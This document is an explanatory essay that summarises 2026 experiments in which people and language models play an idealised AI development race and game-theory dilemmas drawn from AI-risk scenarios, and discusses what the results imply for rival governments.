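Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of online participants play rival companies. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round.

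In each round, both players earned 1 point if they both chose Safe and 2 if they both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, or each got half if they were level. A winner then risked a setback that would wipe out everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A loser faced no such risk and kept its points from the rounds.

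A single round is a deadlock, and only the accumulated risk can make mutual safety the better outcome. The table applies the researchers' formulas to players who make the same choice in every round.

| One player's expected points | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe against Safe (T) | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both Safe (R) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both Unsafe (P) | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Safe against Unsafe (S) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

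At a maximum risk of 10 per cent the whole race is still a deadlock, and at 60 and 90 per cent it is a stag hunt. It would be a prisoner's dilemma only at maximum risks between about 13 and 52 per cent, a range the experiment did not include. A player who can switch moves can beat a constantly Safe player by half a step, at little risk, by choosing Unsafe once and then copying the rival. Playing Safe regardless of the rival is therefore not an equilibrium at any of the three levels.

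Participants chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in the 60 and 90 per cent groups. Before collecting their data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that each person's taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played. They found no support for either prediction.

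The clearest other pattern was that people answered Unsafe play with Unsafe play. When players were roughly level, someone who had just chosen Safe had about 1.8 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. After a round in which both had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

The evidence for this second pattern is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out each player's opening move. The estimates also show the opposite pattern among players who had just chosen Unsafe, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. Nobody assigned the players to lead or trail, so some may have been ahead because they were inclined to take risks. The researchers say that these results are exploratory and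 don't isolate cause and effect. The pattern agrees with Roussel and colleagues' model, in which a laggard has more to gain from racing than a leader, but it is weak confirmation.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, August 2026) tested language models in the same game. The main comparison covered seven models: GPT-5 nano, GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Over the first five rounds, the models' average rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5 nano to 83 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people.

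The next table gives the rates by maximum risk for the five models with published breakdowns. Its top row comes from a simulation in which higher-scoring strategies spread through a population.

| Share of choices that were Unsafe | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation's prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People (from the second round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
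| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

People's choices barely changed with the risk, while the Gemini models' choices changed considerably. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the sharp switch in the simulation, choosing Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest.

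People and AI models differ most in how varied their play is, which averages hide. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns. People produced all eleven, but every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two, and in both of these the two players opened with Safe. GPT-5.4 nano had almost the same average as people, but its play fitted none of the patterns about half the time. A rival that consulted one of these models would therefore be more predictable than a human stranger if the other side knew which model it used, and less predictable if the other side didn't know.

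The models may not have understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller and older model, which recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Qwen's rate of Unsafe play rose from 52 to 61 per cent when the prompt included a card that did the arithmetic for the current round. In other models, telling the player it was a bold executive instead of a cautious one raised the rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, although measured boldness made almost no difference among people.

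### Dilemmas told as stories

Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of situations in *GT-HARMBENCH*. They had GPT-5.1 write 1,535 scenarios, each with the payoffs of a standard game, based on entries in a catalogue of AI risks kept at MIT. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons while a rival makes the same decision. The paper appeared in February 2026, and its later version covers 15 models, each playing against itself.

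In the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, the models cooperated 47 per cent of the time on average. Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98 per cent of the time, GPT-5.2 59 per cent, Gemini 3 Pro 9 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. The average is close to the rate among *Golden Balls* finalists, but that is a coincidence, because it combines models that nearly always cooperate with models that almost never do.

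Reasoning about payoffs can't explain all of these results. Cooperation is easier to justify in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma, and on average the models cooperated more in stag hunts (57 per cent of the time). But Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 cooperated less in stag hunts (70 and 31 per cent) than in prisoner's dilemmas, while Gemini 3 Flash cooperated 85 per cent of the time in stag hunts and 18 per cent in prisoner's dilemmas.

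The story affected the models' choices more than the payoffs did. When Cobben and colleagues removed the story and showed the models only the payoffs, they chose defection, the equilibrium move, about 91 per cent of the time. A government that asked a model whether to pause could get opposite answers from a narrative briefing and a payoff table, so it should try both before relying on either.

Of the rule changes the researchers tested, adding a trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each player improved outcomes most across all the games. It raised the share of choices that were best for both players together by 31 percentage points. In Chicken, promises increased crashes from 6 per cent to 26 per cent when made through messages and to 38 per cent when made through binding contracts. Crashes rose because models that learned the other side would swerve often drove straight on,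 and both sides received such assurances.

Newer models have since played the AI race, though not the *GT-HARMBENCH* scenarios. Pham and colleagues included Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, and ran some of their tests on GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models that neither study covers. Only two models appear in both studies, and their results did not transfer reliably between games. Gemini 3 Flash was aggressive in both, but GPT-5 nano, the most cautious of the seven models in the race, cooperated in only about half of the prisoner's dilemmas.

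### From players to governments

A participant in the AI race experiment could win £2, but winning gave nobody power over the loser. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. In a real race, a careless winner could destroy both sides, which should make a thoughtful player more cautious, but the prospect of permanent defeat should make the same player more willing to race. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

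The players also chose for themselves, while a president answers to voters, generals and allies, and a chief executive to investors. Any of these groups may punish a leader more harshly for being cheated than for joining a race that everyone else has joined. Governments can also consult specialists and deliberate for months, which probably makes them more likely to defect, if they resemble the people who defected more when they deliberated. On the other hand, they usually know far more about each other than two strangers on a game show do.

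Despite these differences, the figures are still useful to someone who would otherwise have to guess. They suggest that a stranger cooperates between 30 and 50 per cent of the time in ordinary versions of the game. One third is a reasonable starting estimate for a race with a low cooperation index and experienced players. The estimate matters to a causal reasoner only in a stag hunt. The rival there has more reason to cooperate than the players in most of these experiments did, so one third may be somewhat low.

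Suppose that catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. A side that thinks its rival has a one-third chance of pausing should itself pause only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above 25 per cent. Now suppose it learns that the rival has delayed a major project at a real loss to itself, and judges that a government that will pause is three times as likely to do this as one that won't. The odds that the rival will pause triple from 1:2 to 3:2, or 60 per cent, and the risk above which the side should pause falls to about 16 per cent. This one piece of evidence changes the estimate by more than the difference in cooperation rates between Hofstadter's friends and the contestants on *Golden Balls*.
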